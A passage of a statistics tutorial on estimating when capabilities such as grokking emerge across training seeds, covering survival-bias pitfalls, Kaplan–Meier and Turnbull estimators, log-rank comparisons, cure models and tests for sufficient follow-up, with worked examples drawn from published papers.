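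Failures may matter less to a developer who can abandon a slow run and start again with a new seed. The three-layer results allow a rough test of this. The published mean and spread imply that the last of the three crossings came at epoch 5,000. If a developer restarted every run that hadn't crossed by then, and 30% of runs succeeded, each success would follow an average of 2.3 failures and take about 15,300 epochs in total, compared with 13,060 for the baseline. Restarting makes Sphere+Fourier much more competitive than its restricted mean suggests, but doesn't restore its apparent threefold advantage. The 30% success rate is very uncertain because it comes from only ten runs.

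The restricted mean can also mislead, because one failed run can dominate it. In the component experiment, nine of ten runs crossed when the researchers left the model's outputs unscaled, at a mean of 911 epochs. When they multiplied the outputs by 10, all ten crossed, at a mean of 1,240. Counting the failed run as 50,000 epochs raises the first mean to 5,820 and reverses the ranking, even though a typical run was probably still faster with unscaled outputs and nine successes in ten is hardly different from ten in ten. Researchers should therefore always report the number of crossings with either mean, and a full survival curve, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is better than both.

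### Tables and fits that keep only the successes

In one experiment in Mehendale and Chopra's *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, the conditional mean hides a clear trend. To test whether simpler weights cause grokking, they limited the rank (the number of independent directions a matrix can use) of one of a transformer's weight matrices. They trained five seeds at each limit and averaged the grokking time over only the seeds that grokked. The last column, which is not in the paper, counts each failed run as 25,000 steps, on the assumption that these runs had the same budget as the paper's main transformer runs.

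| Rank limit | Grokked | Mean over grokked runs | Mean over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no real limit) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 14,100 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 14,350 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 18,050 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 19,850 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 22,500 |

Among runs that grokked, the tightest limit has the fastest mean, but that mean comes from a single run. With all runs included, each tighter limit takes longer on average. When Mehendale and Chopra limited a different matrix, the one that represents the input numbers, to rank 24, four of five runs grokked at a mean of 16,312 steps, against 18,050 for the unrestricted control. Counting the fifth run as 25,000 steps makes the two means equal, so the apparent speedup comes from leaving that run out. The researchers conclude that low rank doesn't speed up grokking, and the means that include every run support this.

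The same bias affects fitted curves. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria trained one run in each of 384 configurations. Training broke down in 28 of them, and 59 of the remaining 356 hadn't grokked by step 150,000. Kataria fitted a formula for grokking time to only the 297 runs that grokked. In the fitted formula, grokking time is proportional to weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling the weight decay cuts the time by about a third.

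The true effect is probably larger than the estimate. At the lowest weight decay, fewer than 60% of runs grokked, while nearly all did at weight decays of 1 or more. The missing slow runs come mostly from low weight decays, which makes grokking there look faster than it is and flattens the estimated slope. In the Pythia example above, a true power of 1 would appear as about 0.3.

Kataria also fitted all 356 runs with a Weibull model, a survival model in which the hazard can rise or fall over time, and reports that the coefficients have the same signs as in the original fit. This is a weak check, because the bias normally shrinks an effect without changing its sign. Comparing the sizes of the coefficients would be more informative.

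Fitting only the runs that succeeded adds little bias when almost every run succeeds. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, also fitted a power law only to runs that grokked, but the fit covers weight decays from 0.1 to 2.0, where the success rate was close to 100% and the mean time fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. Verma used all 210 runs to locate the boundary between mostly failing and mostly succeeding, at a weight decay of about 0.016. Extending the timing fit down to that boundary would have introduced the bias.

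*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) uses one statistic that is vulnerable to this bias and one that is robust to it. Song and Ye trained ten seeds at each combination of model size and dataset. The vulnerable statistic is the average time to reach 99% accuracy, which leaves out runs that didn't reach it within the budget. They calculated this average for memorizing random answers and for generalizing on real arithmetic, and used the model size at which the two averages meet to predict where grokking begins. Discarding slow runs makes each average too short wherever failures are common, which could shift the meeting point.

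One way to estimate where grokking begins is to measure the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing for each of ten seeds, then use the smallest. A run that fits its training data but never generalizes has a long delay, so leaving it out doesn't change the minimum as long as other runs generalize. The minimum does depend on the number of seeds, since an eleventh could lower it but not raise it.

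Researchers can also leave out whole settings. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained small transformers to choose among several possible answers using a selector included in the input. The models ignored the selector and guessed among the candidates for thousands of steps, then abruptly learned to use it. To show how much the waiting time varies between seeds, Sahasrabudhe lists only the settings in which all three seeds learned the task within 50,000 steps. In those settings, the standard deviation ranges from 22% to 71% of the mean, and the longest mean wait is 30,300 steps.

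One setting excluded from the list had 36 candidate answers and a learning rate (the size of each update) twice the highest one at which all three seeds succeeded. Sahasrabudhe reports a wait of 68,350 steps for that setting, more than twice the longest in the list. Whether a borderline setting is included also depends on luck. If 80% of its runs would finish in time, all three will do so only about half the time (0.8 cubed is 0.51). Settings where runs are slow or vary widely are the most likely to drop out, and they matter most for estimating the spread.

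### When selection is legitimate

Leaving out failed runs is reasonable when the quantity of interest exists only in runs that crossed and the conclusion is limited to those runs. Mehendale and Chopra asked whether a network's weights become simpler before or after it groks. A run that never groks has no grokking time to measure from, so excluding it from that comparison loses nothing.

Lin and Wang selected much more heavily for a similar reason, analyzing 30 of the 1,000 seeds they trained. They needed a long plateau in which to briefly change weight decay in copies of each run, so they required one of at least 5,000 epochs in a training run of 10,000. This removed fast runs as well as slow ones, and all the remaining emergence times fall in the second half of training.

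The selection is still sound for studying the mechanism. Lin and Wang kept only 24 of 508 runs in a second task, but in a third they analyzed all 16 seeds without screening. The same pattern appeared, in which changes in weight decay had a disordered effect on timing early in the plateau and an orderly one later. If the pattern depended on the screening, it should have been absent from the third task.

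The shift in generalization time is a timing estimate, and Lin and Wang couldn't measure it for altered copies that hadn't generalized by epoch 40,000, when training stopped. Reducing weight decay late in the plateau delays generalization, so these copies probably include some of the longest delays, and an average over the others would understate the effect. Lin and Wang mark these copies in gray on their maps, which shows where this could matter.

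Researchers studying mechanism also need to include failed runs before claiming to have found a warning sign. Mehendale and Chopra tracked how closely a network's weights resemble simple waves, a pattern typical of networks that have learned modular addition. In the transformers, this measure rose before grokking in nearly every run that grokked, but it also rose in all seven runs that never did. Someone who looked only at the successful runs would have concluded that the measure predicts grokking very well, when it mostly tracks training progress.

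Selection can also exaggerate how much warning a signal gives. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests an alarm meant to go off before a network groks. The median lead was 1,068 steps among alarms that correctly anticipated grokking, but 574 among all grokking runs with an alarm, with a 95% interval that extends to 226 steps after the transition. The alarm never went off in another set of 16 runs, five of which grokked. Those five missed transitions have no lead time, so neither median includes them.

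## Estimating emergence curves from unfinished runs and coarse checkpoints

Estimating a whole emergence curve requires combining runs that crossed with runs that give only a limit on when they could have crossed. The standard method is to choose the survival curve S(t) with the highest likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed records under that curve.

### What each record contributes

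Each run contributes the probability of what its log shows. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) gives the general rule. A run that failed at L and passed at R contributes S(L) − S(R), the probability of crossing between those two points. The other kinds of record are special cases:

| Record | Example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Interval-censored | failed at step 57,000, passed at 58,000 | S(57,000) − S(58,000) |
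| Left-censored | already passed at the first test, at step 20,000 | 1 − S(20,000) |
| Right-censored | had not crossed by step 143,000 | S(143,000) |
| Exact | crossed at step 25,000 | f(25,000), the density |

If the runs are independent, the likelihood is the product of their contributions. In a constructed example of ten runs, five cross, at 10, 25, 40, 80 and 110 thousand steps. The other five stop without crossing, three at 60 thousand steps and two at 143 thousand.

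Suppose first that the hazard is a constant λ per thousand steps. Each crossing contributes λ exp(−λt) and each unfinished run contributes exp(−λC), so the likelihood is

λ⁵ exp(−731λ)

where 731 is the total training observed in all ten runs. Its logarithm is 5 log λ − 731λ, which is highest at λ = 5/731, or about 0.007. That implies a mean emergence time of about 146,000 steps. The conditional mean is only 53,000.

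Failed runs are harder to account for when they never appear in the data. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, distinguishes this case, called truncation, from censoring. If a paper lists only the runs that crossed by step 50,000, each run's likelihood contribution must be divided by 1 − S(50,000), the probability of making the list. Without an assumption about the shape of the curve, the list shows how the crossings are spread over the first 50,000 steps but not what fraction of runs crossed. A recipe that succeeds 5% of the time could produce the same list as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Reporting how many runs were started turns truncated data into censored data, which is far more useful.

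### The Kaplan–Meier estimator on ten runs

Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, found the curve that maximizes the likelihood for exact and right-censored records without assuming any shape. To remain uncrossed at step 143,000, a run has to get past every earlier step without crossing. The estimator therefore multiplies together the share of runs that got past each crossing time:

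S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all crossing times up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that cross at that time and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it. For the ten runs:

| Thousands of steps | Under observation | What happens | Factor | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | one crosses | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 9 | one crosses | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 8 | one crosses | 7/8 | 0.7 |
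| 60 | 7 | three stop | none | 0.7 |
| 80 | 4 | one crosses | 3/4 | 0.525 |
| 110 | 3 | one crosses | 2/3 | 0.35 |
| 143 | 2 | two stop | none | 0.35 |

The three runs that stop at step 60,000 don't lower the curve themselves, but they make it drop further at each later crossing. Each earlier crossing lowers S by 0.1. After step 60,000, we split the weight of the stopped runs equally among the four that remain, so each crossing lowers S by 0.175. In effect, we assume that the stopped runs would have crossed at the same rate as the remaining four.

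The estimate of 0.35 lies between two cruder ones. Counting the three stopped runs as not having crossed by 143 would give 5/10, or 0.5, and leaving them out would give 2/7, or 0.29.

If a crossing and a stop fall on the same step, Kaplan and Meier treat the crossing as slightly earlier. A run that stops at step 80,000 would therefore still count as under observation when another run crosses at that step.

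The median emergence time is 110,000 steps, the first point at which S is at or below one half. The restricted mean is the area under the curve up to the horizon:

10 × 1 + 15 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.525 + 33 × 0.35 = 90.8

That is about 90,800 steps. When horizons differ, averaging min(T, C) directly gives too low an estimate, 73,100 steps here, because it treats the three runs stopped at step 60,000 as if they had crossed there.

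Beyond step 143,000, S could be anywhere between 0 and 0.35, so the unrestricted mean can't be estimated. Kaplan and Meier recommend reporting S at the limit alongside any restricted mean, which here means giving 0.35 together with 90,800.

### How little ten seeds settle

The usual standard error for a Kaplan–Meier curve comes from Greenwood's formula:

variance of S(t) = S(t)² × sum of dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ))

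For the ten runs, the sum at the last crossing is 1/90 + 1/72 + 1/56 + 1/12 + 1/6, or 0.293. The standard error is 0.35 × √0.293, or about 0.19. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from −0.02 to 0.72, which includes impossible negative values. A common correction, which calculates the interval for log(−log S) and converts it back, gives 0.06 to 0.68. The data are therefore compatible with nearly every run having crossed by step 143,000, or with only a third having crossed.

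The median is even less certain. By the same method, its 95% interval starts at step 10,000 and has no upper limit within the observed training. The restricted mean is somewhat more certain. *Restricted mean time lost for survival and competing risks data* (Scheike and Holst, 2026) gives a variance formula for the area under the curve. Using that formula, the restricted mean has a standard error of about 16,600 steps and a 95% interval from roughly 58,000 to 123,000 steps.

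Most of the uncertainty in S(143,000) comes from the last two crossings, which contribute 0.25 of the 0.293 because few runs were left by then. Kaplan and Meier express this uncertainty as an effective sample size, the number of fully observed runs that would give the same standard error. Here it is 6.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 140 runs with the same pattern of crossings and stops.

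Greenwood's formula also fails at the extremes. If all ten runs cross, S and its standard error are both 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. An exact binomial interval is better in that case. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports one for a threshold that all ten of its seeds crossed, and the 95% interval for the true crossing rate starts at 69.2%.

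### When runs have different horizons

If every run has the same horizon, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the fraction of runs that haven't crossed, because its factors cancel, as in 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10. A baseline in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* crossed in 8 of 25 runs, so S at 50,000 epochs is 17/25. Greenwood's formula also reduces to the ordinary standard error of a proportion.

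The estimator becomes useful when horizons differ, as they do when researchers pool experiments with different budgets or analyze runs that are still training. Kaplan and Meier give an example that applies directly. A laboratory tests 100 items for two years and, a year after starting, adds 1,000 more for one year. Of the first group, 30 survive the first year and 15 survive both. Of the second group, 250 survive the year.

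The first group alone gives a two-year survival of 15/100, or 0.15. Kaplan and Meier also use the second group for the one year it was observed. Survival through the first year is then 280/1,100, or 0.255, and survival through the second among those that survived the first is 15/30. Multiplying the two gives a combined estimate of 0.127. Leaving out the 250 items still alive when observation ended, while keeping the 750 from the same group that died, would give 15/850, or 0.018, which they call "an absurd result".

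By Greenwood's formula, the short tests reduce the standard error of the estimate from 0.036 to 0.024, although none of those 1,000 items was observed in the second year. Someone planning a seed experiment could use the same design, with many short runs to measure the early part of the curve and fewer long ones for the tail.

Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) used a version of it in *Too much information*, where they measured how long the logic solver Glucose takes to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. While solving a formula, Glucose records additional facts that follow from it. The researchers added a random 1% of these facts to each of 53 formulas and repeated this 5,000 times per formula, for 265,000 runs in total. Glucose had needed at most 95 minutes for the original formulas, but some of the extended versions took more than ten days.

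They therefore gave each run a timeout of 5,000 seconds plus a random extra time that averaged 12 hours, and estimated the distribution of running times with Kaplan–Meier. Only 12 of the 53 formulas had any run that reached its timeout. The random timeouts let a few runs continue for a very long time, which provided evidence about the slow tail of the distribution without requiring every run to be allowed that long. The running times of a single formula often fell into several clusters, which an average would have hidden.

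### When the reason for stopping matters

All of these estimates depend on the stopped runs having the same prospects as the runs that continued. Whether that holds depends on why they stopped:

| Why the run stopped | Effect on the Kaplan–Meier curve |
|---|---|
| It reached a fixed budget or a random timeout | None |
| A machine failed for unrelated reasons | None |
| It crossed | None for the first crossing, but any relapse goes unseen |
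| Enough of the other runs had crossed, so all remaining runs stopped | None |
| It looked unpromising | The curve falls too fast |
| Training diverged | Depends on the question |

Stopping unpromising runs is the most damaging of these and probably the most common, since it saves compute. Automated searches for good training settings often drop the worst runs at each stage. The runs that continue are better than the ones that stopped, so their crossings are poor predictors of what the stopped runs would have done.

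In the ten-run example, suppose researchers stopped the three runs at step 60,000 because their accuracy was flat, and none of them would have crossed by step 143,000. The correct value of S is then 0.5 instead of 0.35, and the correct restricted mean is 98,000 steps instead of 90,800. If all three had instead been about to cross, the correct values would be 0.2 and 73,100 steps. These limits require no assumption about the stopped runs, so they are worth reporting whenever the reason for stopping is unclear.

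More seeds wouldn't remove the bias. Kaplan and Meier point out that any set of event and stopping times is consistent with a model in which the two are independent, so detecting or correcting the bias takes information beyond the recorded times, such as each run's accuracy when it stopped.

Scheike and Holst describe a correction that reweights the remaining observations within groups. If researchers stopped half the runs with flat accuracy, each flat run that continued would count twice. The correction works only if some runs in every group continue, so it fails under a rule that stops every flat run. I think the best safeguard is to randomly choose a few runs that the rule would stop and let them finish.

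A run has diverged when its error grows without limit and the model becomes useless. How to count such a run depends on what is being estimated. For the share of started runs that will have the capability by step t, a diverged run should count as uncrossed through the whole horizon, because it can never cross. For the time the capability takes when training remains stable, it can count as censored at the point of divergence, provided that divergence is unrelated to how soon the run would have crossed. If the three runs stopped at 60 had diverged, the first estimate would be 0.5 and the second 0.35. A developer who would restart from an earlier checkpoint after a divergence is probably more interested in the second.

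Excluding failures can be reasonable, but the conclusion then applies only to the cases that remain. Krüger and colleagues left out five formulas because the solver ran out of memory on some of their extended versions, so the full running times were unknown. Memory use tends to grow with running time, so leaving these formulas out may make very long runs look rarer than they are.

Stopping a run once it has crossed the threshold doesn't affect S(t), since T is already known, but it leaves unknown whether the capability lasts. The relapses in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* were seen only because every run in its main comparison continued to 50,000 epochs.

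### Crossings known only to an interval

Kaplan–Meier requires an exact time for each crossing, but checkpoints give only the interval in which it happened. If all runs share the same checkpoints and researchers test every one, dating each crossing to the first passing checkpoint gives the correct estimate at every checkpoint. The data don't determine the curve's shape between checkpoints.

Difficulties begin when the intervals overlap. Suppose that four runs have these records, in thousands of steps:

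- Run 1 crossed between 0 and 10.
- Run 2 had already crossed at its first test, at 40.
- Runs 3 and 4 crossed between 20 and 30.

Turnbull's method first finds the smallest intervals to which a maximum-likelihood curve can assign probability, which here are 0–10 and 20–30. It starts each at a probability of one half. It then divides each run among the intervals consistent with its record, in proportion to their current probabilities, and averages the results to get new probabilities. Run 2 could have crossed in either interval, so at first it counts as half a run in each. The new probability of 0–10 is 1.5/4, or 0.375. Run 2 then counts as 0.375 of a run in that interval, so the next estimate is 1.375/4, or 0.344. Repeating the calculation brings the estimate toward one third. Turnbull proved that this procedure converges to a curve with the highest likelihood.

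Using midpoints would put run 2's crossing at 20, although the other runs provide no evidence for a crossing at that time. The estimate of S at 20 would be 0.5, compared with Turnbull's 0.67. The error comes from the width of the interval, so it hardly matters for late crossings in the Pythia runs.

For early crossings, midpoints can also hide the spread between seeds, because every run that crosses between the same two checkpoints gets the same time. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* likewise warns that midpoints can bias early survival estimates and understate standard errors. Midpoints didn't bias its estimate of how many patients relapsed by the end of the trial, as long as patients left for reasons unrelated to their risk. Researchers who want only the share of runs that crossed by the horizon can therefore use midpoints if runs ended early for reasons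 unrelated to their chance of crossing.

Interval midpoints are riskier for measuring how a training setting changes emergence time. In simulations with 100 subjects, *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring* compared midpoints with a likelihood that used the whole interval. In one set of 200 repetitions, the nominal 95% intervals based on midpoints never contained the true value of either of two effects on the event time. With the full likelihood, they contained the true values 96.5% and 80.5% of the time. The gaps between observations in that simulation were wide compared with the effects, so the result applies more to coarse checkpoints than to midpoints in general.

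Turnbull's method has drawbacks too. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* notes that standard errors for averages based on it require techniques such as the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, while midpoints work with existing software. According to *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021), the estimate's error can also shrink with only the cube root of the sample size, so halving it would take eight times as many runs instead of the usual four. A fixed set of checkpoints shared by all runs avoids this slow improvement because it limits the number of probabilities to estimate.

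A single estimated curve may also suggest too much certainty about when the next run will cross the threshold. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (Loots and Coolen, 2026) calculates upper and lower survival curves for one further observation. These bounds always contain Turnbull's estimate and were well calibrated in simulated inspection schemes.

### Comparing two recipes

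The log-rank test checks whether two groups of runs have the same hazard. At each crossing, it calculates one group's expected number of crossings if the hazards were equal, which is that group's share of the runs still under observation. It then adds up the differences between the observed and expected numbers.

In the previous section's hypothetical example, recipe A's five runs crossed at 20, 40, 70, 80 and 90 thousand steps. Two of recipe B's runs crossed at 30 and 60 thousand, and the other three hadn't crossed by 100 thousand. At the first crossing, five of the ten runs belong to A, so A's expected number of crossings is 0.5. At the second, four of the nine remaining runs belong to A, so it is 0.44. Over all seven crossings, A's expected total is 3.02, but A had five. The variance of the difference is 1.67, which gives a z-score of 1.53 and a p-value of about 0.13. The log-rank test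 therefore favours A, which is the faster recipe, even though B had the lower mean crossing time among runs that crossed. With five seeds each, the evidence is still weak.

The log-rank test is most sensitive when one hazard is a constant multiple of the other. This condition is called proportional hazards, and Cox regression assumes it. Tsiatis and Davidian (2025), in *Independent increments and group sequential tests*, note that clinical trials often violate this assumption, which has led researchers to compare restricted means instead. The restricted means for recipes A and B differ by 18,000 steps, with a standard error of about 17,000.

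The choice of method matters most when survival curves cross. Imagine that five of ten runs with recipe C cross between steps 8,000 and 12,000 and the other five never do, while all ten runs with recipe D cross between 41,000 and 59,000. The two recipes could hardly behave more differently, but with both followed to step 100,000, the log-rank test gives p = 0.20, because C's early lead and D's later one largely cancel. Gehan's version of the Wilcoxon test, which gives more weight to early events, finds exactly no difference. The restricted means depend on the horizon:

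| Horizon | Recipe C | Recipe D |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 |
| 100,000 | 55,000 | 50,000 |
| 143,000 | 76,500 | 50,000 |

When curves cross, I would use the restricted-mean difference and plot both curves, because the difference still has a clear meaning in training steps. But researchers have to set the horizon before seeing the results, preferably at a budget that matters for a decision. Otherwise, they could choose 50,000 steps to favor C or 143,000 to favor D. Repeatedly checking a live experiment raises the same problem because, as Tsiatis and Davidian explain, the estimated quantity changes as the available horizon grows.

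*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* crossed five ways of splitting the data with five model seeds in its main comparison and trained both configurations on each combination. The 95% interval for Sphere+Fourier's advantage in restricted mean was 39,480 to 49,128 epochs with one layer and 13,552 to 19,936 with two. These intervals come from resampling both splits and seeds, which matters because 25 runs that share five splits and five seeds contain less information than 25 unrelated runs.

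Two restricted means can also agree because almost no runs had the event before the horizon. In *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, Li (2026) studied how long it takes a network's weights to move a fixed distance from their starting point under momentum SGD, a training method in which each update carries over part of the previous one. The same statistics apply to these exit times as to capability emergence times. Li tested whether the rescaled exit time would stay constant when the learning rate was halved. For the simplest network, the ratio of restricted means was 1.03, well within the preset range of 0.8 to 1.25, but only 3% of paths had exited at one learning rate and none had at the other. Both means were therefore close to the full observation window, whatever the true exit times were. Li reports these percentages and doesn't count the result as support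 for a constant rescaled exit time.

Most of the networks Li studied had only three or four training seeds, and most experiments continued each seed 32 times with different random batches. This gave up to 128 paths per condition, but paths from the same seed share a starting point, so they can't show how much results would vary between newly trained networks. Li therefore calls the bootstrap ranges descriptive and doesn't treat them as confidence intervals or significance tests.

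Results from three or four seeds warrant caution. Resampling four seeds with replacement gives only 35 distinct combinations, and resampling three gives only ten. Even if all four seeds favor the same condition, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, gives p = 0.125. Li later repeated the main comparisons for two networks with 32 new training seeds each. All 32 agreed in every comparison, so the exact 95% interval for the rate of agreement starts at 89%.

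## Telling late runs from runs that will never cross

Most seed experiments end with some runs that haven't crossed. These runs might cross with more training, or they might never cross. The Kaplan–Meier curve up to the horizon C can be identical in both cases, but any forecast beyond C depends on which is true.

### The mixture cure model

The mixture cure model assumes two kinds of run. A fraction π, the non-emerging fraction, would never cross. The others are capable runs, with a survival function S₀(t) of their own that eventually falls to zero. Over all runs,

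S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

If π is 0.2 and half of the capable runs have crossed by step 50,000, then S(50,000) is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. With more training, the curve falls toward 0.2 and levels off there. The name "cure model" comes from cancer research, where π is the share of patients who are cured and so will never relapse. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model describes proportions in a population and doesn't classify individual patients. Likewise, it can't be used to determine whether a particular unfinished run will cross late or never.

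The height at which the curve levels off is an estimate of π, but only if nearly all the capable runs have crossed by then. To see why, suppose we knew S(t) perfectly up to the horizon. We could pick any π from 0 to S(C) and set

S₀(t) = (S(t) − π)/(1 − π)

for every t up to C. This function starts at 1, never rises, and reproduces the observed curve exactly, so nothing observed before C can favor one value of π over another. Training more seeds gives a more precise S(C), and therefore a better upper limit on π, but the lower limit stays at zero.

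Statistical software will still produce an estimate if the user specifies a shape for S₀, such as a Weibull distribution. The early part of the curve then determines the tail, which makes π unique in principle. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed shape, and there are no data beyond the horizon to check it against. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials, each at two follow-up times, in which the early cure-model estimates of mean survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, in a direction nobody could have predicted.

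### Eight crossings in 25 runs

In the one-layer baseline in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, 8 of 25 runs crossed by epoch 50,000. S(50,000) is therefore 17/25, so π, the fraction of runs that will never cross, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.68. Sampling error raises the upper limit to 0.85, the top of the exact 95% interval for S(50,000).

Suppose every run is capable of crossing and the hazard is constant. The eight successful runs trained for a combined 298,800 epochs before crossing, and the other 17 for a combined 850,000, a total of 1,148,800. Dividing by eight crossings gives a mean emergence time of 143,600 epochs. The predicted share of runs that cross by epoch 200,000 is then 1 − exp(−200,000/143,600), or 75%.

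If every run that can cross has already done so, then π, the fraction of runs that can cross, is 0.68, and the share of runs that have not crossed stays at 32% however long training continues.

The conditional mean of 37,350 epochs is roughly 2.7 standard errors later than the mean of about 23,600 that a constant hazard predicts, so a constant hazard doesn't fit well. The 75% figure therefore illustrates how far the forecasts can diverge and shouldn't be taken as a serious prediction.

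A hazard that rises with the square of training time fits better, since it predicts an average of about 36,400 epochs for the runs that cross in time. It also gives a far more optimistic forecast:

| Assumption | Crossed by 50,000 | By 100,000 | By 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capable runs have crossed (π = 0.68) | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Constant hazard, π = 0 | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard rising with the square of time, π = 0 | 32% | 95% | over 99% |

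None of these forecasts is in the paper. All three assumptions are consistent with the number of crossings, and the late average doesn't rule out either the top row or the bottom one. A cluster of crossings around epoch 37,000 could include every run capable of crossing, or only the earliest of a much larger group.

The obvious way to find out is to train some of the unfinished runs for longer. If the constant hazard were right, nine randomly chosen unfinished runs would have only a 4% chance of all reaching epoch 100,000 without crossing. Continuing those nine would take 450,000 epochs in total, a bit more than a third of what the original 25 runs used.

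If all 17 unfinished runs continued to epoch 100,000 and none crossed, that would only put an upper limit on the hazard. The 95% limit over that stretch would be about 3 per 850,000 epochs, or a mean wait of at least 284,000 epochs. That might be enough for a developer with a budget of 200,000 epochs, but not for one planning a run of two million.

### Testing whether the runs continued long enough

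Statisticians call follow-up sufficient when observation lasts beyond the latest time at which an individual capable of having the event could have it. No one knows that time, so tests rely on the length of the flat stretch at the end of the survival curve. *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar, 2021) analyzes a test that compares this stretch with how often events occurred just before it.

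The procedure measures the gap between the last event and the end of the longest observation, then counts the other events in a window of the same length ending at the last event. If events were still arriving steadily when observation ended, the gap should be about as long as the usual spacing between events, so the window should contain few of them. A high count means that events had been frequent and then stopped.

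The test starts from the hypothesis that follow-up was too short. Under that hypothesis, Maller and colleagues show that in large samples the probability of counting at least k events is (3/4)^k. Their 5% cutoff is 9.41, so the count must be at least ten. (Ten events give a p-value of 0.056, so eleven are needed to get strictly below 5%.)

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply the test to 261 leukemia patients. The last relapse, treatment failure or death came on day 1,679, and the longest observation ended 980 days later, on day 2,659. The window therefore covers the 980 days before the last event, from day 699 to day 1,679. It contains 19 events, which is convincing evidence that events had nearly stopped. The survival curve is flat at 0.327 after day 1,679, so about a third of the patients appear to be long-term survivors.

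A long flat stretch at the end of a survival curve can be misleading without a count of the deaths shortly before it. In one of Maller and colleagues' examples, 4,248 patients had a type of brain tumor, and the curve suggests that 32% were cured. The last death came at month 435, and observation continued for another 68 months, until month 503. Only three other deaths occurred in the 68 months before the last one, which gives a p-value of 0.42. Even with thousands of patients, deaths had become so rare by then that 68 months without one is unremarkable.

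The (3/4)^k rule assumes that individuals leave observation at different times, so few remain near the end. Training runs often share one horizon, which changes the probabilities. If crossings arrive at a steady rate up to the horizon, the gap after the last crossing has the same distribution as the spacings between earlier crossings. The chance that the crossing before the last falls within the window is then 1/2, the chance that the two crossings before the last both do is 1/4, and the chance for k crossings is (1/2)^k. Five crossings in the window would be enough (p = 0.03). This calculation isn't from Maller and colleagues, and it requires a roughly steady crossing rate across the window and the gap, which is doubtful when they cover much of the training run.

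For the baseline with eight crossings, the count can't exceed seven because the last crossing is excluded, so the baseline could never meet the published cutoff. Under the shared-horizon rule, it would pass if the crossings were tightly bunched and ended near epoch 40,000, and fail if they were still occurring at epoch 49,000. An average of 37,350 is compatible with either case, which is a good reason to publish every run's crossing time.

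*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) reports that 11 of 16 copies of a network trained on 30% of an arithmetic table grokked between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. Training ended at epoch 40,000, and the paper notes that the latest transition left 2,161 epochs in the budget. But the 11 crossings came about 900 epochs apart on average, and if they had continued at that rate, a gap of 2,161 epochs would occur about 9% of the time. If the crossings were evenly spread, a window of that length before the last one would hold only two or three others, so the five remaining copies could easily have been late. When the same network was trained on 25% of the table, no copy grokked within the budget, so the upper limit on π is 1.

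Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe another approach, which fits a cure model and divides the share of capable individuals still waiting at the end by the share of all individuals still waiting. A ratio below 0.05 counts as sufficient follow-up, provided the estimated cure fraction is above 0.025. The ratio for the leukemia data is 0.006. For the grokking baseline, the ratio is 1 under the constant hazard with π = 0 and 0 if all capable runs have crossed, so the result would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, test for "practically" sufficient follow-up, which allows a small, specified share of capable individuals to be still waiting. This suits training runs because emergence times rarely have a definite maximum.

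Researchers also need to test for sufficient follow-up separately at each model size or training setting. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) points out that follow-up can be sufficient for a pooled sample but not for every group in it. If a sample pooled fast and slow recipes, the fast ones could produce enough crossings for the sample to pass the test before any run of the slow recipe had crossed. One of the paper's proposed methods tests only the group in which sufficient follow-up is least likely.

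### Plateaus that don't last

Passing the test doesn't prove that a plateau is permanent. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated two groups of 2,500 patients in which nobody was cured. The hazard rose and fell in a regular wave, and observation ended between times 2 and 3, when the hazard was close to zero. Both survival curves appeared to level off at around 55%. The data passed a test for a cured group and a test for sufficient follow-up, and a fitted cure model estimated cure fractions of 0.560 and 0.539.

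Putter and Andersen then followed the same patients for longer, to between times 6 and 7, near the next low point of the hazard. The curves now leveled off at about 25%, and the data passed both tests again. More than half of the patients who had seemed cured had since had the event. Putter and Andersen conclude that "nothing is known beyond the last time of censoring".

They concede that the wave looks contrived, but a common learning rate schedule could produce something similar. Many recipes reduce the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training. The weights then barely move, so the curve may flatten even if some of the remaining runs would have crossed under a longer schedule. Restarting such a run with a higher learning rate would change the recipe, so the cleanest test is to train new runs with the longer schedule from the beginning.

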